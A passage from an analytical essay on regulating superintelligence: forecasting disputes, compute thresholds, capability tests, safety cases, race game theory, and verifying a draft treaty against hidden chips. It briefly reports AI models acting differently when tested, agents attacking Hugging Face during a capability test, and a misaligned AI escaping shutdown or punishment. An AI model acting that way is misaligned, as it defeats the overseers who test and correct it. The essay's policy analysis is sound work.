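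The second half of the dilemma is a reason to act early. People eventually removed lead from petrol, but they might never regain control of a superintelligence that had escaped it. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can later correct. That favours restrictions on superintelligence if governments can lift them once they prove unnecessary.

Critics doubt that governments would fix bad AI rules. *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI* points to America's poor record of doing so and contrasts it with the success of the lightly regulated internet. The policy scholar Bronwyn Howell, in AEI's *Regulating AI*, says that uncertainty is "a two-sided thing", because constraints imposed too soon also stop good developments.

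The history of biology gives some support to each side. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Two years later, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict safety rules for the research it funded, although nobody could quantify the danger. As work continued without a disaster, the NIH relaxed the rules in stages from 1979, and a large biotechnology industry grew up. Experts had identified a worrying kind of research before it did any harm, and officials loosened the rules when the evidence supported doing so. But the feared dangers did not materialise, so the episode does not show that regulators would recognise a real danger.

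In 2014, the American government paused funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause also covered work on infecting mice with MERS, which scientists needed for testing treatments. McGinnis is right that officials who try to forbid only dangerous research will stop useful research too, but in this case they noticed the mistake, and the NIH exempted several projects within months.

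### Risks that nobody can measure

Even regulators who know what harm they fear may not know how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who see AI as normal technology, argued in 2024 that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In their view, a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, so forecasters must be able to explain how they arrived at a probability.

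An estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI could be based on past cases or a reliable theory, but there are no past cases of superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, though none ever has, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and human government. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

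Their best evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower.

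A forecaster's good record on other questions does little to show that their estimates for rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who judge every event perfectly, except that one never reports a probability below 1%. Their scores differ only on very rare events, and so slightly that it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell them apart under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare disasters for a lifetime without anyone noticing.

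They also suspect that scoring encourages high estimates, because one common rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong. This is less convincing for extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would do best to give a low number.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a perversity claim. As a reader commented beneath the essay, uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

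In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replies that governments have long regulated dangers they could not measure precisely, including climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He thinks that if governments were forbidden to act on beliefs that reasonable people reject, a large share of existing law would be invalid. He accepts that regulation might still be wrong if its costs seemed greater than its benefits, but he objects to treating uncertainty by itself as a reason to wait.

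Tokson also thinks that forecasters have more evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. They can split the risk into parts, estimate the probability of each from experience, and multiply the results. Machines already exceed people in some narrow fields, and existing AI systems have often pursued the wrong goal. One system that had to sort data quickly deleted the data because that was quickest. Humans, the most capable species, have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

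People can still disagree widely after multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one person puts the chance of superintelligence at 20%, the chance that it is misaligned at 10%, and the chance that it then causes extinction at 10%, for a total risk of 0.2%. Another person who says 80%, 60% and 50% gets 24%, which is 120 times as high, and neither person's estimates are absurd. Splitting up the risk is useful mainly because it shows which estimate they should argue about.

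For decisions under such uncertainty, Tokson recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule works well when one option clearly has the milder worst case. Requiring AI companies to report accidents, for example, would at worst waste some paperwork. A ban in one country is harder to judge by this rule because, if McGinnis is right about rivals, it could also end in catastrophe. Maximin also applies only to catastrophes that are reasonably possible, so using it still requires some judgment about probability.

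Tokson relies on the claim that a majority of AI experts see at least a 10% risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on how the question was worded, and only one wording produced a majority. But his main point does not require a majority. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that NASA spends money on asteroids although an existential impact is very unlikely, and argues that a shortage of mature ideas does not justify neglecting AI.

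Tokson is more convincing than Narayanan and Kapoor on whether governments may act before they can measure the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is stronger against a policy that depends on a particular estimate of the risk, such as an expensive ban that its supporters would drop if the risk were 0.1% rather than 10%.

### Compute thresholds

Regulators do not have to recognise dangerous research if they can measure something that usually accompanies danger. The easiest thing to measure is the computation that goes into training, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can estimate the total before they start:

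FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text from which it learns. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with about 37 billion parameters active at a time. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Within weeks DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3. On tests of mathematics and programming, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models.

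As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold misses more of the models it was meant to catch. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model two years later with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would then catch many more harmless models. Over 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the middle of 2025, and none had caused a catastrophe. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024, but only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look.

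### Capability tests

The closer look at a model is usually a test of whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Success proves that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because better prompts and extra tools can bring out abilities that the testers missed. Tom Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the improvements of this kind that they studied helped at least as much as a fivefold increase in training computation. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Claude Opus 4 seemed to do in Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

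Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out. If a model does nothing dangerous in *n* independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate of dangerous behaviour is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be 0.3%. If people used that model a million times a day, it could do something dangerous 3,000 times daily.

Tests also raise false alarms, because a model that answers exam questions about viruses may be little help in a laboratory. And tests take place after at least some training, when a dangerous system may already exist. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a capability test.

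### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must present a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues wrote that an AI developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, or that it is trustworthy despite its abilities. The argument from inability will fail as models improve, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to show that a model is trustworthy.

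Safety cases largely answer McGinnis's first claim, because officials no longer have to know in advance which research is dangerous. They can forbid anything its developer cannot show to be safe. But this also blocks safe systems whose developers cannot prove they are safe, which may favour large companies that can afford the paperwork.

A safety case can also be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company with a product to launch has a strong motive to make the same assumption about its own system.

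Regulators can combine these methods. Suppose developers train 1,000 models, five of them dangerous. A compute threshold picks out four of the dangerous models and 50 harmless ones. Tests and safety cases then stop three of those four, along with 10 of the harmless ones, so the regulator misses two dangerous models. That is a poor result by the standards of aviation, but if each dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk falls from about 41% to 19%. If each dangerous model is certain to cause a catastrophe, the regulator has achieved almost nothing, because the two it missed will still cause one.

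### Paying for safe AI

McGinnis models his alternative on the NIH, which funds medical research that panels of scientists have judged worthwhile. He wants similar panels to fund projects that both advance AI and include safeguards. The budget would start small and grow if the research succeeded. He doubts that a prize would work, because the government cannot define what would win it. He thinks that if friendly AI kept a lead in computing power, it could help people guard against less friendly systems and spot dangers from other new technologies.

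This proposal is hard to reconcile with his first claim, because if officials cannot recognise dangerous research, a grant panel may not recognise safe research either. McGinnis could reply that a bad ban does more harm than a bad grant, since it stops a whole field rather than wasting some money, and that scientists are better judges than officials. The first reply is good, but the second is weaker because a regulator can consult the same scientists.

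Subsidies can also backfire. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers later used this method to make language models more helpful and less offensive, which made them safer. But the method also helped turn those models into products such as ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race between companies.

Governments have barely tried the policy. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems, with some of the money coming from a private charity. The NIH, by comparison, spends more than $45 billion a year. Companies and charities have paid for much of the other safety research. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research published between 2017 and 2022.

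The results so far are mixed. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's output also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, so it may partly have learned to behave well when observed. The same year, a team at Google DeepMind reported that a popular method for finding concepts inside a model was worse than simpler techniques at detecting harmful requests, and moved much of its effort elsewhere.

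McGinnis predicted in 2010 that programmers could fairly easily correct a machine's indifference to human welfare. Sixteen years later, they can train a model to respond politely and usually follow instructions, but a company with its own safety researchers still failed to keep its agents from attacking Hugging Face. More money might well speed up progress, and governments have spent too little so far to show much about what a large programme could achieve.

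Developers would also have to use whatever the research produced. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) points out that leading AI laboratories are under heavy pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the full cost of the harm they cause. Such a laboratory may leave out an effective safeguard that makes its product slower or more expensive. Subsidies alone do not change this, although a government could attach conditions to its grants or combine them with rules. Most new American cars had seat belts by the late 1960s, but only about 14% of drivers wore them in 1983. New York passed the first state law requiring their use in 1984, other states followed, and by 1990 about half of drivers wore them.

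## Whether rivals would stop, and whether a ban could be verified

A law against superintelligence would protect nobody for long if another country built it, so the law's value depends on what rivals do. New York's seat-belt law, by contrast, made New Yorkers safer even before other states followed. McGinnis argued that rivals would not stop and that nobody could check whether they had.

### A race between two states

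Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The table gives their payoffs if no catastrophe happens, with A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6 and 6 | 0 and 10 |
| A races | 10 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

A state that races alone gains a large advantage over its rival. If both race, each spends heavily and neither gets ahead, so both are slightly worse off than if both had held back. Let *p* be the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and assume it is the same whether one state races or both do. A catastrophe leaves each state with −100 instead of its payoff in the table.

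If B holds back, A gets 6 by holding back too. By racing, A gets on average

10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*.

This is more than 6 only while *p* is below 4 ÷ 110, or about 3.6%. If B races, A gets 5 − 105*p* by racing and −100*p* by holding back. Racing is therefore better by 5 × (1 − *p*), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain.

If *p* is below 3.6%, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and McGinnis would be right to expect appeals for restraint to fail. Above 3.6%, each state does best by matching the other, so both racing and both holding back are stable outcomes, and whether a state holds back depends on how far it trusts the other to do the same. At *p* = 10%, each state gets 6 if both hold back and −5.5 if both race, and A should hold back if it thinks B is at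 least 39% likely to do so. At *p* = 5%, that threshold rises to 76%.

The payoffs are invented, so 3.6% has no special significance. If a catastrophe counted as −1,000, the threshold would be about 0.4%. But estimates of the risk do fall on both sides of 3.6%. Both medians in the 2022 forecasting tournament were lower, and the median in the latest AI Impacts survey was much higher. Governments that believe different experts could end up in a race that one of them wants to avoid. A government that puts *p* at 1% will race, and a rival that puts it at 10% will race too if it expects the first to race.

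That result assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that a lone racer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and that competition raises the chance to 10%. If B races, A now gets −5 by holding back and −5.5 by racing, so A should hold back even if B does not.

Inspections could deter a calculating government from racing even if they missed most cheats. At *p* = 2%, a state that races alone expects 7.8, which is more than the 6 it gets by holding back. If a secret racer who is caught in time ends up with 0, cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors catch more than 23% of cheats in time.

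### How competition affects caution

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assume that everyone races and ask how careful the racers will be. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

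A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *d*, the other team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. This is worth doing if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, or *s* > *d* ÷ *e*, where *e* is the hostility between the teams. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to overtake is therefore *d* ÷ *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and complete hostility (*e* = 1), that level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.25, the level rises to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

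In the two-state game *p* was fixed, but here it depends on how close the race is and how much the rivals fear each other, so diplomacy could lower the risk even if nobody stopped. The actual lead seems to be short. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

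Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that sees a rival just behind it has a reason to skimp on safety. Information about whether a rival is keeping a promise has the opposite effect in the two-state game. Inspectors would therefore do best to report whether a state is complying and reveal as little as possible about how advanced its research is.

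### Whether a technology can be stopped

*Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes the common claim that nobody can hold back a technology. American companies cannot enrich uranium without government oversight or sell a new drug without approval, and every state requires a licence even to style hair. Yudkowsky and Soares think that many such rules do more harm than good, but take them as proof that people can slow a technology when they want to.

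Most of these examples show only that a government can restrain its own citizens. A country does not fall behind its rivals by licensing hairdressers. Technologies that somebody had a strong reason to pursue anyway are a better test.

Nuclear weapons are the usual example. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 is part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies that did not build their own. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built bombs, while North Korea joined, left and built one too. The treaty was still a success because the world could survive a few failures. Scher and colleagues think a ban on superintelligence would have to work without a single failure. The treaty also let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it,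 whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to bind the leaders in AI. But nobody would have to give up a superintelligence they already had.

Restraint on human cloning seems to have held better. Dozens of countries forbid it, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, although scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996 and scientists in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018. However, a cloned baby would bring no military advantage and little profit, and the procedure would be dangerous for the child, so there is little temptation to race ahead alone. Determined individuals may still break such a norm. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of twin girls, which became known in 2018 because he wanted credit and announced it. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

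The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying case. The Soviet Union helped draft this treaty, which took effect in 1975, and broke it from the start. Its secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a leading scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Another defector, Ken Alibek, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

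The convention had no inspectors, so it is poor evidence about treaties that do. But it shows that a large state can hide a forbidden programme for well over a decade, and that suspicion alone can lead a state to continue one. This is a problem for the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think people doubt that the race can stop mainly because they don't understand that superintelligence would kill everyone. If leaders were convinced that *p* was 50%, they would badly want both sides to stop, but a leader who expected the other side to continue would still have a slight reason to race.

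### From the garage to the chip factory

McGinnis wrote in 2010 that people could do AI research in a garage, and at the time he was right. Two years later, Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the current AI boom, on two gaming graphics cards in his bedroom.

The most advanced models now need thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging. Three companies make the chips' fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues still think chip production would be fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. Nuclear inspectors had a similar advantage with uranium, because a state that wants a bomb needs a scarce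 material and large plants to process it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. A data centre can look like a warehouse, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites. The chips come from a handful of factories, where inspectors can count them.

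### The draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a full draft treaty. Its unit of computing power is the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. The main rules are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
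- A developer who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must hand over the code and give access to the data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing.
- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility open to inspectors.
- Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and members normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty.
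- Members forbid research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train.

People could go on using existing chatbots, and developers could get exemptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars. But the limit on training is strict. It is a tenth of the European threshold, and DeepSeek's V3 would have exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

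Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would govern together, each with a veto, reflecting their lead in AI. This creates a serious weakness, because a surprise inspection of a suspected site would need both countries' agreement, and either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, gives the inspected state no right to refuse. The draft partly compensates by encouraging both countries to keep using their spies and satellites.

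If a state tries to build superintelligence anyway, other members may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its data centres. The draft cites the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States do, so a threat to bomb their data centres would be much less believable and, if believed, much more dangerous. Between those two countries, the treaty would depend mostly on each expecting that if it cheated, the other would resume the race.

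### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing such a treaty into three tasks. GPUs are the most common kind of AI chip. Inspectors have to make sure that nobody misuses the chips in declared facilities, that all new chips go to such facilities, and that no large group of existing chips stays hidden.

Declared chips are the easiest of the three in principle. Inspectors can install cameras, measure how much power and data the chips use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. They can also slow the connections between groups of chips. This hinders training, which requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, but still lets them answer users' questions, which takes much less. If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can have them switched off.

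Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they had examined needed years of development, although inspectors with full access to a building could make up for some of the missing technology. Armies and intelligence agencies would probably resist such access. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address this resistance, since they consider only what is technically possible.

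New chips can also be controlled, because few factories can make them. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to its destination. If that failed, governments could stop production, which would be extremely expensive but would not require trust.

Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Epoch AI has located data centres that hold about three million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or about 15%. It looked only for very large sites and used public information, so a serious search would find more. Epoch AI has also traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. That leaves 4.5 million, of which it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Some of these may be in China, since Scher and colleagues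 estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s there.

Knowing who bought a chip does not reveal where it is. Satellites can find a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for some 10,000 H100 chips, mainly because other buildings of that size rarely have a row of large cooling towers. At 1 MW, a data centre needs only the kind of cooling unit found on hospitals and supermarkets, and at 0.1 MW it fits into a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

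Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 MW stands out, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much, and a site with its own generators would not appear in the records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state tried hard to hide a site, inspectors could not rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

### What a hidden site could do

Suppose that a state hides 1,000 chips and that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, about 40% of an H100's rated speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. To reach the treaty's limit they would need

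10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The site would use about 1 MW, a tenth of what satellites can reliably detect. The chips would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, which almost any government could afford, and they would make up about one in 20,000 of the world's supply.

Scher and colleagues expect faster training because they assume the chips use less precise arithmetic and waste less of their capacity. The table shows both estimates.

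| Hidden chips (H100s) | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP in this example | Time according to Scher and colleagues | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 hours | Yes, unless the state hides it very well |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1.2 days | Probably, but this is near the limit |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 12 days | Probably not |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 4 months | No |
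| 16 | 0.016 MW | 5 years | 2 years | No |

The draft's timetable for such sites is optimistic. Under the schedule in its appendix, governments would find every group of more than 1,000 H100s by the tenth day, but the paper says elsewhere that it is unclear how easy groups of that size would be to find. The treaty text gives members 120 days to gather every group above the 16-chip limit, but the appendix projects that this will take up to two years.

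A state could break the limit without building a superintelligence. Even the models above the European threshold have not caused a catastrophe, and the 1,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The low limit therefore provides a safety margin, and a state that cheated on a small scale would use up some of it without immediately endangering the world.

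Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would each require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP and forbid it only above 10²⁷, a thousand times the MIRI limit. Someone evading the ban would need about 80,000 chips to reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, compared with 80 to reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴, and a site with 80,000 chips is hard to hide. A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it permits more powerful models, and nobody can say in advance that they would be safe.

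In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, partly because underground tests were hard to detect. An AI treaty could likewise begin with large data centres and extend to smaller ones as inspection improved. But this would give states time to hide chips before the rules covered them.

States could also cheat openly. The draft lets members keep their declared chips, so a country that threw out the inspectors could use those chips at once. A million H100s would reach even 10²⁷ FLOP in about 29 days. Destroying all the chips would remove this danger, and Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against destruction because existing AI systems are useful. They also mention a compromise in which American and Chinese officials could each permanently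 switch off the other country's chips. Each government would have to accept that its rival could shut down part of its economy, and that hackers might learn how to do the same.

### When training needs less computation

The safety margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to train a given model falls to a third each year, a rate close to Epoch AI's. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the 1,000 hidden chips could then train it in a month. After about eight and a half years it would take 10²² FLOP, and developers could train it without telling anyone.

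Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. After a jump like that, inspectors might not learn that their limit was too high until somebody had exploited the discovery. And if researchers learned to train large models over slow connections, a state could divide its chips among many small sites, each of which looked harmless.

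Lowering the limit to keep pace would eventually mean inspecting home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be feasible and say it would be wrong in any case. They conclude that a lasting ban has to slow the research itself. If it does not, verification provides a delay of years rather than decades.

### Verifying limits on research

Research leaves fewer traces than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s would fit in a garage, and the draft treaty lets anyone keep twice that much computing power without inspection. McGinnis's remark is out of date for training large models, but it still describes much of the research.

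However, a method that works in a small experiment often fails in a large model, so researchers need many more chips to find out which ideas work at scale. If inspectors checked the code for every large training run in a declared facility, a secret laboratory could not use its discoveries there without exposing them. It would have to train its models on hidden chips as well.

The number of people to watch is also fairly small. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are able to advance the most capable systems. Of the 28 measures he lists, he considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising against secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their evidence and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty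 could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Pasechnik's defection shows how much one insider can reveal, but by then the Soviet programme had been running for some 15 years.

For known AI companies, Scher prefers automatic checks of their code. He also suggests full-time inspectors like those at American nuclear power plants. Both would expose much confidential work, and Scher warns that governments could abuse such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

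Most researchers would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on forbidden research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, even 10% would stretch the four-year margin to about 42 years. But Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research soon. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and it might have no scientists who could defect. He considers hidden data centres the hardest problem for research limits too.

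Scher deliberately does not specify which research a treaty should forbid. Inspectors cannot check compliance with a rule until it is written, so McGinnis's complaint that officials cannot identify dangerous research applies here too. The draft treaty would leave the details to a technical committee, and either the United States or China could veto the committee's decisions.

### How long a ban could last

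The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and governments had dealt with misuse and the concentration of power. They suggest this could take decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

Few arms treaties have held for that long when one side saw an advantage in leaving. The great powers agreed in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to scrap dozens of warships, but Japan gave notice in 1934 and the limits expired two years later. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of violations. The MIRI draft also allows withdrawal, but a departing country must give 12 months' notice and either surrender its AI chips or make them unusable. A country leaving to build superintelligence would be the least likely to comply, and the other members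 would then have to decide whether to use force.

A ban also needs public support at home, which may fade if the ban works and nothing goes wrong. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have suggested that preventing small AI accidents could be a mistake, because they might persuade the public to accept a permanent ban. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is right to let people come to harm for such an uncertain benefit. The accident would also have to be serious enough to alarm people but not so serious that it was too late to act. AI companies could describe anything smaller as a fixable fault, which is roughly how some commentators explained the attack on Hugging Face.

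Sterri and Skjelbred propose relying on job losses instead. If AI replaced many workers quickly, trade unions and threatened businesses might demand an international freeze, which would incidentally protect humanity from superintelligence. The job losses would have to be fast, because people who lose their jobs one by one tend to blame themselves, and governments can calm them with small concessions. They therefore consider whether people who fear AI should support faster automation at first. They admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power and give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI, and that the plan might collapse if the public learned of it.

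A public revolt over lost jobs might also come too late, because a laboratory can build a dangerous system before most employers have adopted its predecessor. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that developers need paying customers to finance each new model, so automation should come first. That is plausible for private companies, but a government that funded its own project would not need customers. The conditions for a revolt were missing in the spring of 2026, when American unemployment was still low. And a movement that formed to protect jobs might settle for limits on replacing workers, which would leave secret military research untouched.

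## Whether law can bind a system smarter than its enforcers

Treaties, inspections and limits on training apply to the engineers, executives and officials who decide whether to build a superintelligence. Whether any law could govern the machine's behavior once it is built is a separate question, and arguments that regulation is futile often treat the two as the same. A superintelligence might well ignore a court order, but a court can still imprison the head of the company that built it.

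Some rules work only if both the developer and the AI system comply. For example, a law requiring every AI agent to have an off switch depends on the developer installing the switch and the agent not interfering with it.

### Why people obey the law

Fear of punishment is only one reason people obey the law. They also obey out of habit, because obeying benefits them (a firm keeps its contracts so that others will deal with it), and because they think the authorities have a right to give orders. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed more than 1,500 people in Chicago in 1984 and found that this last belief predicted obedience better than the fear of getting caught.

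*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) finds a similar division in legal theory. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin treated laws as commands backed by punishment. In the twentieth century, H. L. A. Hart replied that people in a working legal system also use its rules to judge their own conduct, so many would comply even if nobody were watching.

A threat works only on someone who has something to lose that somebody else can take away. Suppose an AI gains 10 by breaking a rule and loses 100 if people catch and punish it. If it weighs expected gains against expected losses, the threat deters it only when the chance of punishment is above 10%, and a superintelligence that could hide or fight back might make that chance very small. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, add that a misaligned AI already expects people to shut it down or reprogram it. If that leaves it only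 5 to lose, even certain punishment will not outweigh the gain of 10.

Sanctions can motivate an AI that has a goal. A paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, does not fear death, but it would avoid a punishment that left it with fewer paperclips. Veitch (2025) says in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that sanctions cannot motivate autonomous AI at all. That is too strong for a system with a goal, but it may be closer to the truth about present language models, which may have no stable goal for a punishment to interfere with.

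Incentives could work on a superintelligence as long as people control something it wants. Habit and respect for the law would have to come from its training, since nobody could count on teaching them to a superintelligence already acting on its own.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

None of these methods would be enough if Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, is right that people cannot fully control advanced AI. In his example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes the order literally stops in the middle of the motorway. A car with some common sense pulls onto the hard shoulder, and one that infers why the passenger gave the order drives on to the next toilets. A car that acts on its own estimate of what is good for the passenger drives to the gym without waiting for an order. Each car leaves less of the decision to the passenger than the one before.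 Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control or hand it to the AI, but neither choice gives them both control and safety.

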